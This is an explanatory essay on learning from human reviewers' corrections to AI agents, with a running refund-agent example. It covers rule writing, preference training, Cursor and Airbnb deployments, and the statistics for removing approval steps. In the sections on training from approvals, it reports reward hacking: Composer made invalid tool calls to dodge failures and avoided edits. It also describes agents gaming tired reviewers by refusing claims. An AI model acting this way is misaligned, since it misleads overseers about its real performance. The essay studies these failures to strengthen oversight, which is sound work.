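H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose four runs check whether the customer has already received a replacement and refuse the refund, while four don't check and pay it. The choice to check fully explains the outcome, so the score is 1 bit, and an expert's answer about whether to check could change the outcome. If all eight runs pay whether or not they check, the score is zero.

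The expert sees the chosen decisions together and writes one short rule, plus a description of the mistake it prevents. The agent first attempts a task without the rule, and receives the rule for a second attempt only if the first fails in the way described. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and test, by 11.7 points on average. Applying the rules all the time lowered one weak agent's accuracy by up to 17.6 points. The retailer can't retry a refund it has already paid, but it could use this approach at an approval step, where a rejection shows that the first attempt failed. The "expert" in these tests was Claude Opus, so the tests didn't measure how well busy staff would write such rules.

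Repeated rewriting also makes rules too broad, because it tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. "Refund late returns for customers of eight years" can become "be flexible about late returns". In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 puzzles that it had already solved without notes. The model updated its notes after each puzzle, using the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. The retailer should keep the original corrections and consult them whenever it revises a rule.

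**Contradiction.** Rules that people add one at a time eventually clash. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) searched coding agents' instruction files for conflicts and confirmed 16 of the 28 it flagged. One file gave two different folders for the same kind of component. *Arbiter* (2026) found four direct contradictions in an agent's standing instructions. The instructions required the agent to use a to-do list tool constantly but banned the tool during certain tasks.

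Software can flag clashes like these, but some reflect a real disagreement between reviewers. If one clerk accepts late returns from loyal customers and another never does, a manager has to choose. Putting the rules in code can hide the disagreement, because a program like SF Express's stops at the first rule that decides the case, so the order of the rules determines the result even if nobody has discussed the disagreement.

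A rule that was right when someone wrote it can also become outdated. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects whose instruction files asked for conventions that the code no longer used. Two coding agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. One of them, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Adding one sentence that gave the existing code priority raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

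That sentence worked because the file was always the outdated source. If a retailer told its agent to follow past practice over written policy, the instruction would undo every policy change the retailer made. The retailer would be safer having the agent report the conflict and letting a person settle it.

GitHub (2026) has its Copilot agents check a stored convention before they use it. Each convention includes references to the lines of code that support it, and if those lines have changed, the software prompts the agent to store a corrected version. In a trial with real users, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had this memory and 83% when it didn't. The retailer could link each rule to the policy paragraph or supplier contract behind it. GitHub also deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, which would suit a retailer less well because a rule about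 Christmas returns would be deleted every February.

### Approving and testing a rule change

Changing a rule is also an action, and a mistake can be expensive. If a bad rule spoils 30 refunds a week at $200 each, it costs $6,000 in a week, while an hour of a manager's time might cost $60. The retailer should require approval for changes to its refund rules even where it no longer reviews individual refunds.

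The person responsible for refund policy should approve the rule, because they can tell a company norm from one clerk's habit. The reviewer who made the correction should confirm that the wording matches what they meant. A model can draft the rule but shouldn't approve it. GitHub stores a project's conventions only from the work of people with permission to change its code. Cursor lets Bugbot activate rules automatically once enough feedback supports them, though users can edit or delete them. Automatic activation is reasonable when a bad rule leads to an annoying code review comment, but a person should approve rules that can trigger refunds.

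Each version of the rules needs a number, the name of its approver and a link to the corrections that led to it. If the retailer also records the version number with every refund, it can find the refunds a faulty version affected and go back to the previous version of the rules.

Before a new version goes live, the retailer should run a regression test by applying the old and new versions to the same past cases and comparing the results. Zha and colleagues report that a practitioner at SF Express skipped this test when replacing the 62 rules with a simple four-rule decision tree. Average accuracy on the 111 test cases fell to 66.8%, below the 70.3% that models achieved with no rules.

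A new version of the rules can raise the overall score while breaking cases that used to work. It may, for example, fix nine refunds and break six. In a test on legal questions, Zha and colleagues' first round of changes raised average accuracy from 83.9% to 84.9% but lowered accuracy on one type of question by 36 to 50 points, depending on the model. A second round recovered that loss and raised the average to 92.2%. Someone should therefore read every case whose answer changes and compare results for each type of refund.

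The test also needs enough cases. To have a 1 − δ chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects a share ε of cases, the retailer needs about

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

Reviewing 30 cases gives a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 10% of refunds, but an error that affects 1% takes 300 cases. A batch of 15, like the one in the automated version of Trace2Policy, has a 46% chance of containing no example of an error that affects 5% of cases.

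Rules should be tested partly on cases that played no part in writing them. SF Express's refined rules averaged 78.9% on the 111 cases that had shaped them. On 40 unseen cases they averaged 75.1%, slightly below the first draft's 76.4%, although the refined rules were much better at assigning categories (52.2% against 36.4%).

The past decisions may be wrong as well. SF Express's auditors saw the program's recommendation before they decided, so they may have agreed with it more often than they otherwise would have, making it look more accurate than it was. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat for anyone who evaluates an agent this way. The retailer can avoid the problem by building its test set from requests that its clerks decided without seeing the agent's answer.

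## Training the model on reviewers' decisions

Training changes the model itself instead of adding written rules or stored examples to its input. It suits norms that staff apply consistently but struggle to put into words, such as how warmly to write to a customer whose second kettle has broken. The drawback is that nobody can read what the model has learned. If a trained agent starts refusing late returns, a manager cannot look up the rule and its author, as they could with written rules. They can only test the model and, if necessary, go back to an earlier version.

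### What each decision supplies

Suppose the agent proposes an $80 refund. A reviewer who approves or rejects it supplies a score, such as 1 or 0. A reviewer who changes it to $68 supplies a corrected answer for the model to copy and a comparison showing that $68 is better than $80. A comment such as "we don't refund delivery on late returns" gives the reason for the decision, which the score and the edit leave out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when an agent offers several options, the user's choice among them is also a preference.

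Comments are the hardest to use, because training needs a text to imitate or a number to increase. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that extracts users' remarks from conversations and converts them into training data. One of its methods applies the feedback to particular parts of the agent's work instead of scoring the whole, because, according to the paper, a single score loses too much of what the user wanted.

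### From decisions to a training method

Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give the reviewer's corrected answer to the customer's request. Preference training uses the pair of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning uses the reviewer's score as its reward.

Training a model only on good answers can also make bad answers more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model only on the preferred replies in a set of conversations, and the rejected replies became more probable as well. Supervised fine-tuning rewards the words in the right answer but doesn't penalize wrong answers. An email refunding $80 and one refunding $68 share nearly every word, so training the model to write one probably makes it more likely to write the other.

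ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, adds the missing penalty. For a given request, call the preferred answer w and the rejected one l. P(w) is the model's average probability for each piece of text in w (a geometric mean, so that long answers aren't penalised for their length). The odds of an answer are P / (1 − P). The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average over all pairs of

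L = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

where

L_SFT = −log P(w)

L_OR = −log σ( log [ odds(w) / odds(l) ] )

and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). L_SFT is the ordinary supervised loss. L_OR is large when the model favours the rejected answer, and λ sets how much that matters. The experiments on larger models used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.25, so the penalty is mild.

Suppose P is 0.5 for the $68 email and 0.6 for the $80 one. L_SFT is then 0.69 and L_OR is 0.92. If training raised both probabilities by 0.1, L_SFT would fall to 0.51, as though the model had improved, but L_OR would rise slightly to 0.94, with the wrong amount still more likely. If training instead raised P to 0.6 for the $68 email and lowered it to 0.4 for the $80 one, L_OR would fall to 0.37.

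An older method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, usually after a separate round of supervised fine-tuning. ORPO combines fine-tuning and preference training in one round and needs no frozen copy, so it takes less computation.

### Airbnb's support pilot

The fullest published account of a company training a model this way comes from Airbnb, which used ORPO on the judgements of its customer support staff. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds relevant documents and drafts two replies to each customer. A member of staff decides what to send. In the pilot, 40 people who supported US customers by message annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each, alongside their normal work. They handled about as many customers as colleagues who didn't annotate.

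They recorded four things:

1. Which of the two replies was better, and by how much.
2. Whether they used the reply, and why.
3. Whether the documents behind it were relevant.
4. What knowledge was missing, such as a policy or an unrecorded practice they had relied on.

The fourth item is a direct request for the unwritten norms that an agent lacks. In a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases, checks found 76.5% of these notes sound when staff wrote them during the conversation and 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. The other three items could wait without any measurable loss. Each took a median of one to two minutes.

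Before the pilot, Airbnb collected such labels separately, in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and updating the models took three months. Collecting them during live work cut the update time to weeks. The labels also matched what staff went on to do more closely. For document relevance, the agreement score rose from 0.436 to 0.923.

The table compares the existing system with versions retrained on the two kinds of label.

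| Measure | Existing system | Separate labels | Live labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant documents found among the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources staff cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Staff used the retrained system's replies 4.5% more often. In direct comparisons, people preferred its reply 60% of the time and the old system's 33%.

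Retraining on the separate labels would have produced between 40% and 70% of each gain in the table, so the live labels account for only part of the improvement. The test cases also came from the live annotations, which probably favours the model trained on them. The helpfulness score is other models' prediction of what staff would prefer, and it agrees with expert judgements about 80% of the time. The results are still encouraging, because every measure improved and staff used more of the replies.

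A language model also checked the annotations and removed 34.5% of the examples intended for the reply-writing model. With this filter, the system found more of the relevant documents and cited sources more accurately, while helpfulness and correctness hardly changed. A company that plans to train on all its reviewers' decisions will probably have to discard many of them.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the training on other models. Helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and from 0.379 to 0.606 for one with 8 billion. They call the effect on the helpfulness of the largest model, with 70 billion, mixed, although its reported score rose slightly, from 0.632 to 0.644. After the training, the smallest model was about as helpful as the largest had been without it. For a company that already uses a strong model, the training may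 therefore reduce the agent's cost rather than improve its performance.

### Preferred replies and correct citations

Training on the replies that staff clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the preferred replies that staff had also used, the citation score was 0.137, 11.4% above its original level, and helpfulness was 0.718, 3.5% above its original level.

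A plausible reason is that staff can like a reply for its tone without checking its sources, but read one more carefully when they are about to send it to a customer. If so, the retailer should trust labels from real decisions more than ratings that nobody acts on.

### Three uses of one edit

Airbnb's staff chose between replies, but people who review drafts more often edit them. An edit can serve as a corrected text, a preference pair, or a penalty that software calculates from how much the reviewer changed. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, from January 2026, compares these three uses and proves that each has different weaknesses.

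For supervised fine-tuning, the decisive quantity is γ, the smallest chance that an edit turns a draft into the best possible answer. The trained model falls short of the best achievable one by at most roughly

ε + k · (1 − γ) · D

where D is the distance between the original model and the best one, and k is a constant. More edits reduce ε but do nothing to the other term. Suppose busy reviewers correct the refund amount and leave a clumsy apology alone. A model that copies their emails will learn the right amount and the clumsy apology, however many emails it sees.

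The guarantees for preference training and reinforcement learning have no such term. A pair shows only that the edited email is better than the draft, which is true even when the edit is incomplete. But both methods need past drafts that cover the kinds of answer a better model would give, and reinforcement learning also needs a cost function simple enough to learn. The proof for preference training assumes that users consistently move from worse answers towards better ones, which tired reviewers may not do.

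In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. A language model played the user. In some runs it corrected everything the user would dislike, and in others only a random part. The table shows how much editing the trained model's output needed on average, relative to its length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
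|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Corrected text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, training the model to copy corrected summaries helped a great deal when the edits were complete and hardly at all when they were partial. Training on preference pairs worked best for emails, but when the edits were complete, it left summaries worse than they were without training. Combining the two losses, as ORPO does in a different form, worked far better for summaries than either loss alone, but barely helped with emails when the edits were partial.

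The last row describes a system that keeps all the trained models and gives more work to the one whose output needs the least editing. It was never the best, but it had no bad failures. A company that doesn't know how thoroughly its reviewers edit could reasonably choose it. The experiments didn't include reinforcement learning because the version in the proof was too hard to run. They also didn't involve human reviewers.

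The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how wrong a refund is. Changing $80 to $68 alters one number, while rewriting a greeting alters a whole line, so training the model to minimise editing would give more weight to the greeting. The retailer would do better to measure the difference in dollars.

### Cursor's accept and reject decisions

Cursor, the maker of Bugbot, trains two products on live user responses. Its Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

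0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer bad ones. The model improved largely by getting better at deciding when to offer help. A retailer could use the same kind of reward to teach an agent when to decide a refund itself and when to pass it to a person.

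Few companies handle enough requests to copy Cursor's method. Its reinforcement learning needs fresh decisions about the new model's behaviour after each update, because decisions about the old model no longer match what the new one does. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and can complete a cycle in about two hours. At 1,000 requests a week, the retailer would need more than 7,000 years to handle as many requests as Tab does in a day. Its reviewer, who catches 12 of the 20 weekly errors, produces about 600 corrections a year. That may be enough for some supervised or preference training, but written rules will probably be worth the effort sooner.

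Cursor applies a similar approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest for such an elaborate system, but they could add up if they recur with each version.

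Other companies use live signals more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a conversational model in commercial use. It reports predicting whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat, but using those predictions only to select training examples. It calls effective reinforcement learning on such signals an open research question.

### Tired approvals become false labels

Software that trains on approvals treats each one as evidence that the action was right. Suppose that in ten of its 20 weekly errors, the refund agent wrongly refuses loyal customers who returned something a few days late. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate corrects six and approves four, so most of the examples show the right decision. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers corrects about one and approves nine. The agent then learns to refuse these customers, and nothing in the training data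 distinguishes the nine wrong approvals from the week's hundreds of sound ones.

Even alert reviewers produce noisy labels. Agreement among the three AI personas in Turan's study was only 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how false approvals affect models over many rounds of training. Small models worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the user. In the customer service tasks, 80% of the attempts accepted for training had actually failed. The software had correctly detected the customers' gratitude, but the customers couldn't see the company's database, so a customer might thank the agent for cancelling flights that it hadn't cancelled.

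After 30 days, the larger of two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. False approvals may explain only part of that drop, because the same model also fell to 13% when it trained only on verified successes. Each kind of training was run only three times, so the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance.

The evidence from a simulated shop was clearer. In seven of the 20 runs where the model learned from users' reactions, it trained on a failed attempt on the first night. Six of those seven runs ended with scores of 3 or less out of 100, while 12 of the other 13 ended at 28 or above. The models had between zero and six examples to learn from that night, so one bad example had a large effect. A large model trained on thousands of decisions should be much less sensitive to a single bad example.

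Kongsilp's remedy was to train only on reactions in which the user gave a clear verdict. In a test on recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups that the software counted as successes from 15.8% to 1.0%. For two weeks, four of five runs with this filter did nearly as well as runs trained on the true outcome. By day 60 they had lost most of the gain, possibly because only about two examples a day passed the filter.

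The retailer can likewise leave out approvals that took a few seconds and those from shifts in which the reviewer missed planted errors. It also needs some labels that aren't influenced by the agent's proposal. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a person and an automated judge label each sampled conversation separately. A second, stronger reviewer steps in only when they disagree, and sees both answers before deciding.

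### Rewarding what reviewers accept

Even careful labels record what reviewers accepted, which is not always what was right. Mitchell and colleagues argue that training can make this problem reinforce itself. A tired reviewer approves confident, easy-to-skim summaries, so training makes the agent produce more of them. These summaries are harder to question, so later reviewers check even less. This can happen whenever a company measures success by approval, even if no developer intends it.

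Mitchell and colleagues call the cycle "potential" and don't show all of it in an experiment. But Cursor has seen the underlying mechanism, in which a model finds a way to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

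Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. They also argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, because people with work to finish complain. This argument is weaker for refunds, since customers who are refunded too much seldom complain.

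If the refund agent learns to game its reviewers' approval, it will most likely do so by refusing claims. If reviewers correct wrongful refusals less often than wrongful payments, as the Greek teachers' marking suggests they might, an agent trained on approvals is rewarded for refusing doubtful claims. Its approval rate would rise while the retailer lost good customers.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how well people oversee the agent, and watching whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire. The retailer can also train partly on later outcomes, such as whether a manager reverses a refusal or the customer orders again. Cursor does something similar by tracking whether an edit stays in the code. These outcomes arrive late and depend on more than the agent's work, but a reviewer's fatigue doesn't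 affect them.

### Missing labels after review stops

When the retailer stops reviewing a class of refunds, it also stops collecting labels for that class. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial, so a risk model built on released defendants may be wrong about those detained. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turned down.

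Suppose the retailer's software flags 100 of the week's 1,000 refund decisions as doubtful, and a person reviews only those. If the reviewer finds ten errors, the retailer still doesn't know how many of the other 900 decisions are wrong. Training on the 100 would also teach the agent from an unusual set of cases. In Kongsilp's customer service tests, about three-quarters of the verified successes came from airline tasks. The larger model improved on those tasks, from 28% to 35%, but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it never practised. The tests were small, but the telephone score fell in all six runs of this kind.

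The remedy is to keep reviewing a random share of the unflagged decisions and to weight each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of selection. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) uses this review pattern in a simulated credit business, where people check every flagged case and 5% of the unflagged ones. The retailer here checks 10% of its unflagged decisions.

| Decisions | Number | Chance of review | Reviewed | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
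|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 100 | 100% | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 10% | 90 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | – | 190 | 11 | – | 20 |

The estimated error rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Dividing the 11 errors by the 190 reviewed cases would give 5.8%, which is far too high because the flagged cases are over-represented. Counting only the flagged errors would give 1%, which is too low.

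In general, if πᵢ is the chance that a person reviews case i, and N is the total number of cases, the estimate is

error rate = (1/N) × the sum of 1/πᵢ over all errors found

The estimate is unbiased: it is right on average over many random samples. Each error among the 900 has a one in ten chance of being selected and counts as ten when selected, so it contributes one on average. Horvitz and Thompson introduced the idea in 1952, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) applies it to human checks of AI judgements.

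An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one week. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that small selection probabilities produce large weights and unstable estimates. If the retailer reviewed only 1% of the unflagged decisions, or nine a week, it would find no error in about nine weeks out of ten and estimate 1%. In the tenth week it would usually find one, count it as 100 errors and estimate 11%. Sample size therefore matters a great deal when a company is deciding whether to remove an approval step.

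An automated judge can make the estimate steadier. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) predict the outcome of every case, then correct the predictions with the weighted audit. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and more precise if they are good. In a partly simulated test with four agents, adjusting the judge's verdicts with one fixed set of error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points in an agent's success rate. With a random audit, the bias stayed below 0.3 points. Ameur and colleagues recommend the audit as the default wherever a company can pay for human review.

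The method works only if every case has some chance of selection and the software records that chance. If a supervisor picks the cases that look interesting, nobody knows the right weights. Airbnb may also face this difficulty, because Zhao and colleagues propose making annotation optional and using weights to correct for who responds. Airbnb would have to estimate how likely each person was to respond, and a wrong estimate would bias the result.

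Weighting doesn't correct for reviewers' mistakes either. If they catch 60% of the errors in the cases they see, the estimate will average 1.2% when the true rate is 2%. The retailer can divide the estimate by the catch rate if it has measured that rate with planted errors. It can use the same weights in training, so that a correction from the 10% sample counts ten times as much as one from a flagged case. A mistaken correction from the sample would also count ten times as much, so a second person should check the sampled corrections before the model learns from them.

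## How much evidence justifies removing an approval step

Suppose a reviewer has checked 300 of the refund agent's refunds and found no errors, and a manager asks whether the agent can now pay refunds without approval. The answer depends on how many of the agent's errors the reviewer would have caught and how much an undetected error costs.

### Approval rates

An approval rate depends on both the agent and the reviewer. The refund agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong, so a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, approves 99.7%, so inattention makes the same agent look better. If the agent got 10% of its decisions wrong, that inattentive reviewer would still approve 98.6%, more than a perfect reviewer approves when the agent gets only 2% wrong.

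An approval rate can also hide errors that reviewers correct before approving. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time range or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the mistake every time if it worked alone. A company should therefore count approvals without changes separately and keep rejected and expired requests in the total. It should also check what happens after approval, because a rising approval rate is a bad sign if the number of reversed actions is rising too.

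Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposal to widen an agent's authority once reviewers approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but no measurement supports that cutoff. An error on a refund of $50 or more costs the retailer $360, so a 5% error rate on 500 such refunds a week would cost it $9,000 a week.

### Clean cases and the true error rate

Even with a perfect reviewer, a clean record can be luck. If the agent is wrong with probability p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

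(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in a series of their own operations. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases. After 300 refunds without an error, the agent's error rate could still be as high as 1%.

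A reviewer who catches only a share d of errors sees them at the rate d·p, so the bound becomes 3/(n·d).

| Cases with no error found | Perfect reviewer | 60% catch rate | 13.6% catch rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 22% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

The catch rate is also an estimate. If the retailer measured 60% from 20 planted errors, the true rate could be 39%, which would raise the bound after 300 clean refunds to 2.6%.

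*READY or Not* (2026), which assesses business agents against a 95% confidence bound, found that results depend heavily on the assumed success rate of human review. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 policies tested then sent every case to a person.

Some approval systems trust an agent after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that an agent with ten clean cases could still have an error rate of up to 25.9%. This figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the chance that the next action is wrong. Ten cases are too few to distinguish a flawless agent from one that gets about a quarter of its actions wrong. Taneja and Weber sell their own approval system, but anyone can check the calculation.

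Taneja and Weber also raise the harder problem that the approval record shows how the agent performs under review, while the company needs to know how it will perform without review. If a reviewer was quietly fixing the bad cases, a clean record is evidence of the reviewer's performance rather than the agent's. They know of no way to close this gap using the approval record alone. The retailer can narrow it with other evidence, such as planted errors or refunds that a second person decides without seeing the first decision.

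### The number of clean cases each action class needs

The value formula for review supplies a target. With the other costs set to zero, as before, review stops paying for itself once the error rate falls below c/(d·L), where c is the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. Setting the upper bound equal to that figure gives the number of clean cases the retailer needs:

n = 3L/c

The reviewer's catch rate cancels out of the formula because a reviewer who misses more errors supplies weaker evidence, but their reviews are also worth less. With a very poor reviewer, the formula therefore justifies removing the check because it is useless, which doesn't show that the agent can be trusted. At a 13.6% catch rate, reviewing the larger refunds stops being worth its cost once the error rate falls to 4.1%. The retailer should improve the review before accepting those losses.

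The table applies the formula to the earlier action classes, with hypothetical volumes.

| Action class | Loss per error | Cost of review | Clean cases needed | Volume | Time needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Decide a refund under $50 | $40 | $2 | 60 | 500 a week | A day |
| Reply to a written complaint | $150 | $2 | 225 | 50 a week | A month |
| Decide a refund of $50 or more | $360 | $2 | 540 | 500 a week | Just over a week |
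| Close an account for suspected fraud | $420 | $2 | 630 | 20 a week | Seven months |
| Change a supplier's bank details | $5,000 | $10 | 1,500 | 10 a month | 12 years |
| Change prices across the whole shop | $20,000 | $20 | 3,000 | 1 a week | 58 years |

This evidence will never justify removing approval for the last two classes. Jarmak similarly concludes that when failures are rare and expensive, a spotless record doesn't justify giving the agent more authority if the deployment can't produce enough cases. Taneja and Weber's system permanently requires approval for 13 of its 33 action classes, including deleting a code repository and changing access rights, because a clean record doesn't make these actions reversible. A company that wanted an exception for a sufficiently accurate agent would need decades of its own data to show that it had one.

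A good agent may still make a mistake before it reaches 540 refunds. Taneja and Weber's system then restarts the count at zero, so reaching the target can take a long time. For a 2% tolerance, the system requires 149 clean cases in a row. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 2% would need 965 approvals on average to get there, while one with a 0.5% error rate would need about 220.

A clean run found by restarting is also weaker evidence than one specified in advance, because even the agent with a 2% error rate will eventually complete 149 cases in a row without an error. The retailer could instead fix the number of cases beforehand and allow for a few errors. One error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3. For the larger refunds, the retailer would then need 540 cases with no errors, about 850 with one or about 1,130 with two. It has to choose one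 of these tests before it starts, because extending a disappointing test until the numbers improve gives the agent more chances to pass by luck.

Even with a bound on each refund, the total loss can be large. At an error rate of 0.9%, 500 larger refunds a week include four or five errors, which together cost about $1,600. A retailer that can't absorb that weekly loss needs a stricter limit. It should also expect some action classes to pass the test by chance. If 20 classes all had error rates exactly at their limits, on average one would still pass a test at 95% confidence.

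### Removing approval in stages

A company can remove approval for some actions and keep it for others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports growing support for graduated autonomy and cites Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

The least risky way to start is for the agent to make proposals while people do the work. SF Express works this way, so it can compare the agent's decisions with its auditors' without extra labelling. Zha and colleagues suggest that high-confidence cases could gradually skip review as accuracy improves. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of survey respondents relied on people to check agents' output. Some of the teams it interviewed already skipped some reviews by having a model score each answer, sending the low-scoring ones to experts and checking only a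 random share of the rest.

The next table sets out hypothetical stages for refunds of $50 or more.

| Stage | Who decides | Condition for entering | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Clerks decide, and the agent records what it would have done | The agent passes tests on old cases | – |
| Full approval | A reviewer decides on each proposal | The agent matches the clerks on 200 refunds, apart from differences that a manager has explained and fixed | A serious kind of error that the tests missed |
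| Approval of exceptions | A reviewer decides flagged refunds and audits 10% of the others | 540 refunds with no error found | Two errors within 100 audited refunds, or one that costs over $1,000 |
| Audit sample | The agent decides, and a reviewer audits 10% | 540 audited refunds with no error found, which takes about 12 weeks | The same |

The audited refunds in the third stage are better evidence than the approvals in the second. The agent paid them without a reviewer, so they show how it performs in the conditions the retailer is about to extend. The retailer still has to correct for errors the auditor misses.

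*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes similar stages for each of an agent's skills. A person must authorise every promotion, but the software demotes a skill automatically when corrections become too frequent. This asymmetry makes sense for refunds, because an unnecessary week of full approval for this class costs the retailer at most $1,000 in staff time, while an agent that has started to misread the policy repeats its mistake until somebody intervenes.

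One of their promotion rules is less sensible. It requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, so an agent that needed no corrections in either period could never advance. A low, steady rate should be enough if the reviewer is paying attention. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, so they recommend occasionally planting errors.

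Evidence about one type of action doesn't apply to another. Jarmak points out that you can't tell from hundreds of successful server restarts whether an agent can safely replace passwords. Likewise, ten thousand correct small refunds wouldn't show that the refund agent can safely change a supplier's bank details.

A track record also applies to only one combination of model, instructions and tools, and Jarmak argues that changing any of them reopens the question of whether the approval step can be removed. Two models with nearly equal general scores differed by 17 points on Epoch AI's own work, so a newer model could easily be worse at refunds. A new tool makes new errors possible. If the agent can now issue store credit, for example, its record contains no cases of it choosing between credit and cash. If the returns policy changes, some old approvals become evidence of behaviour that is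 now wrong.

The retailer should therefore restart the count after any such change and ask its supplier not to replace the model without notice. Restarting means about a week of full approval for the larger refunds, but seven months for account closures, which is longer than many models remain current. For classes whose cases accumulate slowly, a reasonable compromise is to regression-test the new version on the recorded cases and then move the class back one stage.

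### Dodge's sampling plan

Factories faced the same problem long before software did. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for inspecting goods on a continuous production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the plan and its later variants. Applied to refunds, it has two steps:

1. Check every refund until i in a row are correct.
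2. Then check only a random fraction f. When a checked refund is wrong, return to step 1.

In the long run, the plan checks this share of all refunds:

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

Suppose i is 100 and f is 10%. If the agent's error rate is 1%, a period of full checks lasts 173 refunds on average and a period of sampling lasts 1,000, so F is about 23%. If the error rate is 5%, the agent rarely gets 100 in a row right, and F is about 95%. The retailer doesn't need to know the error rate in advance, because the number of checks adjusts to it.

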